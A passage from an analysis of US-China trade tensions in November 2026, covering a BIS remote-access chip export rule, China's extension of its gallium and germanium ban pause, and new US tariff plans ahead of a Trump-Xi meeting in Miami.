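The exchange also shows that Washington will trade away some controls that it has justified on security grounds. That weakens its case when it asks allies to give up sales for the sake of security. Washington kept some controls out of the negotiations, though. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day they met. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened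 countermeasures. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce.

China nevertheless renewed its pause on the gallium and germanium ban on 24 November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needed to stop a spiral of new American controls, and that restoring its rare earth restrictions would wreck the truce.

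The day after China renewed the pause, the United States announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. China said it reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, less than a month before the truce expires.
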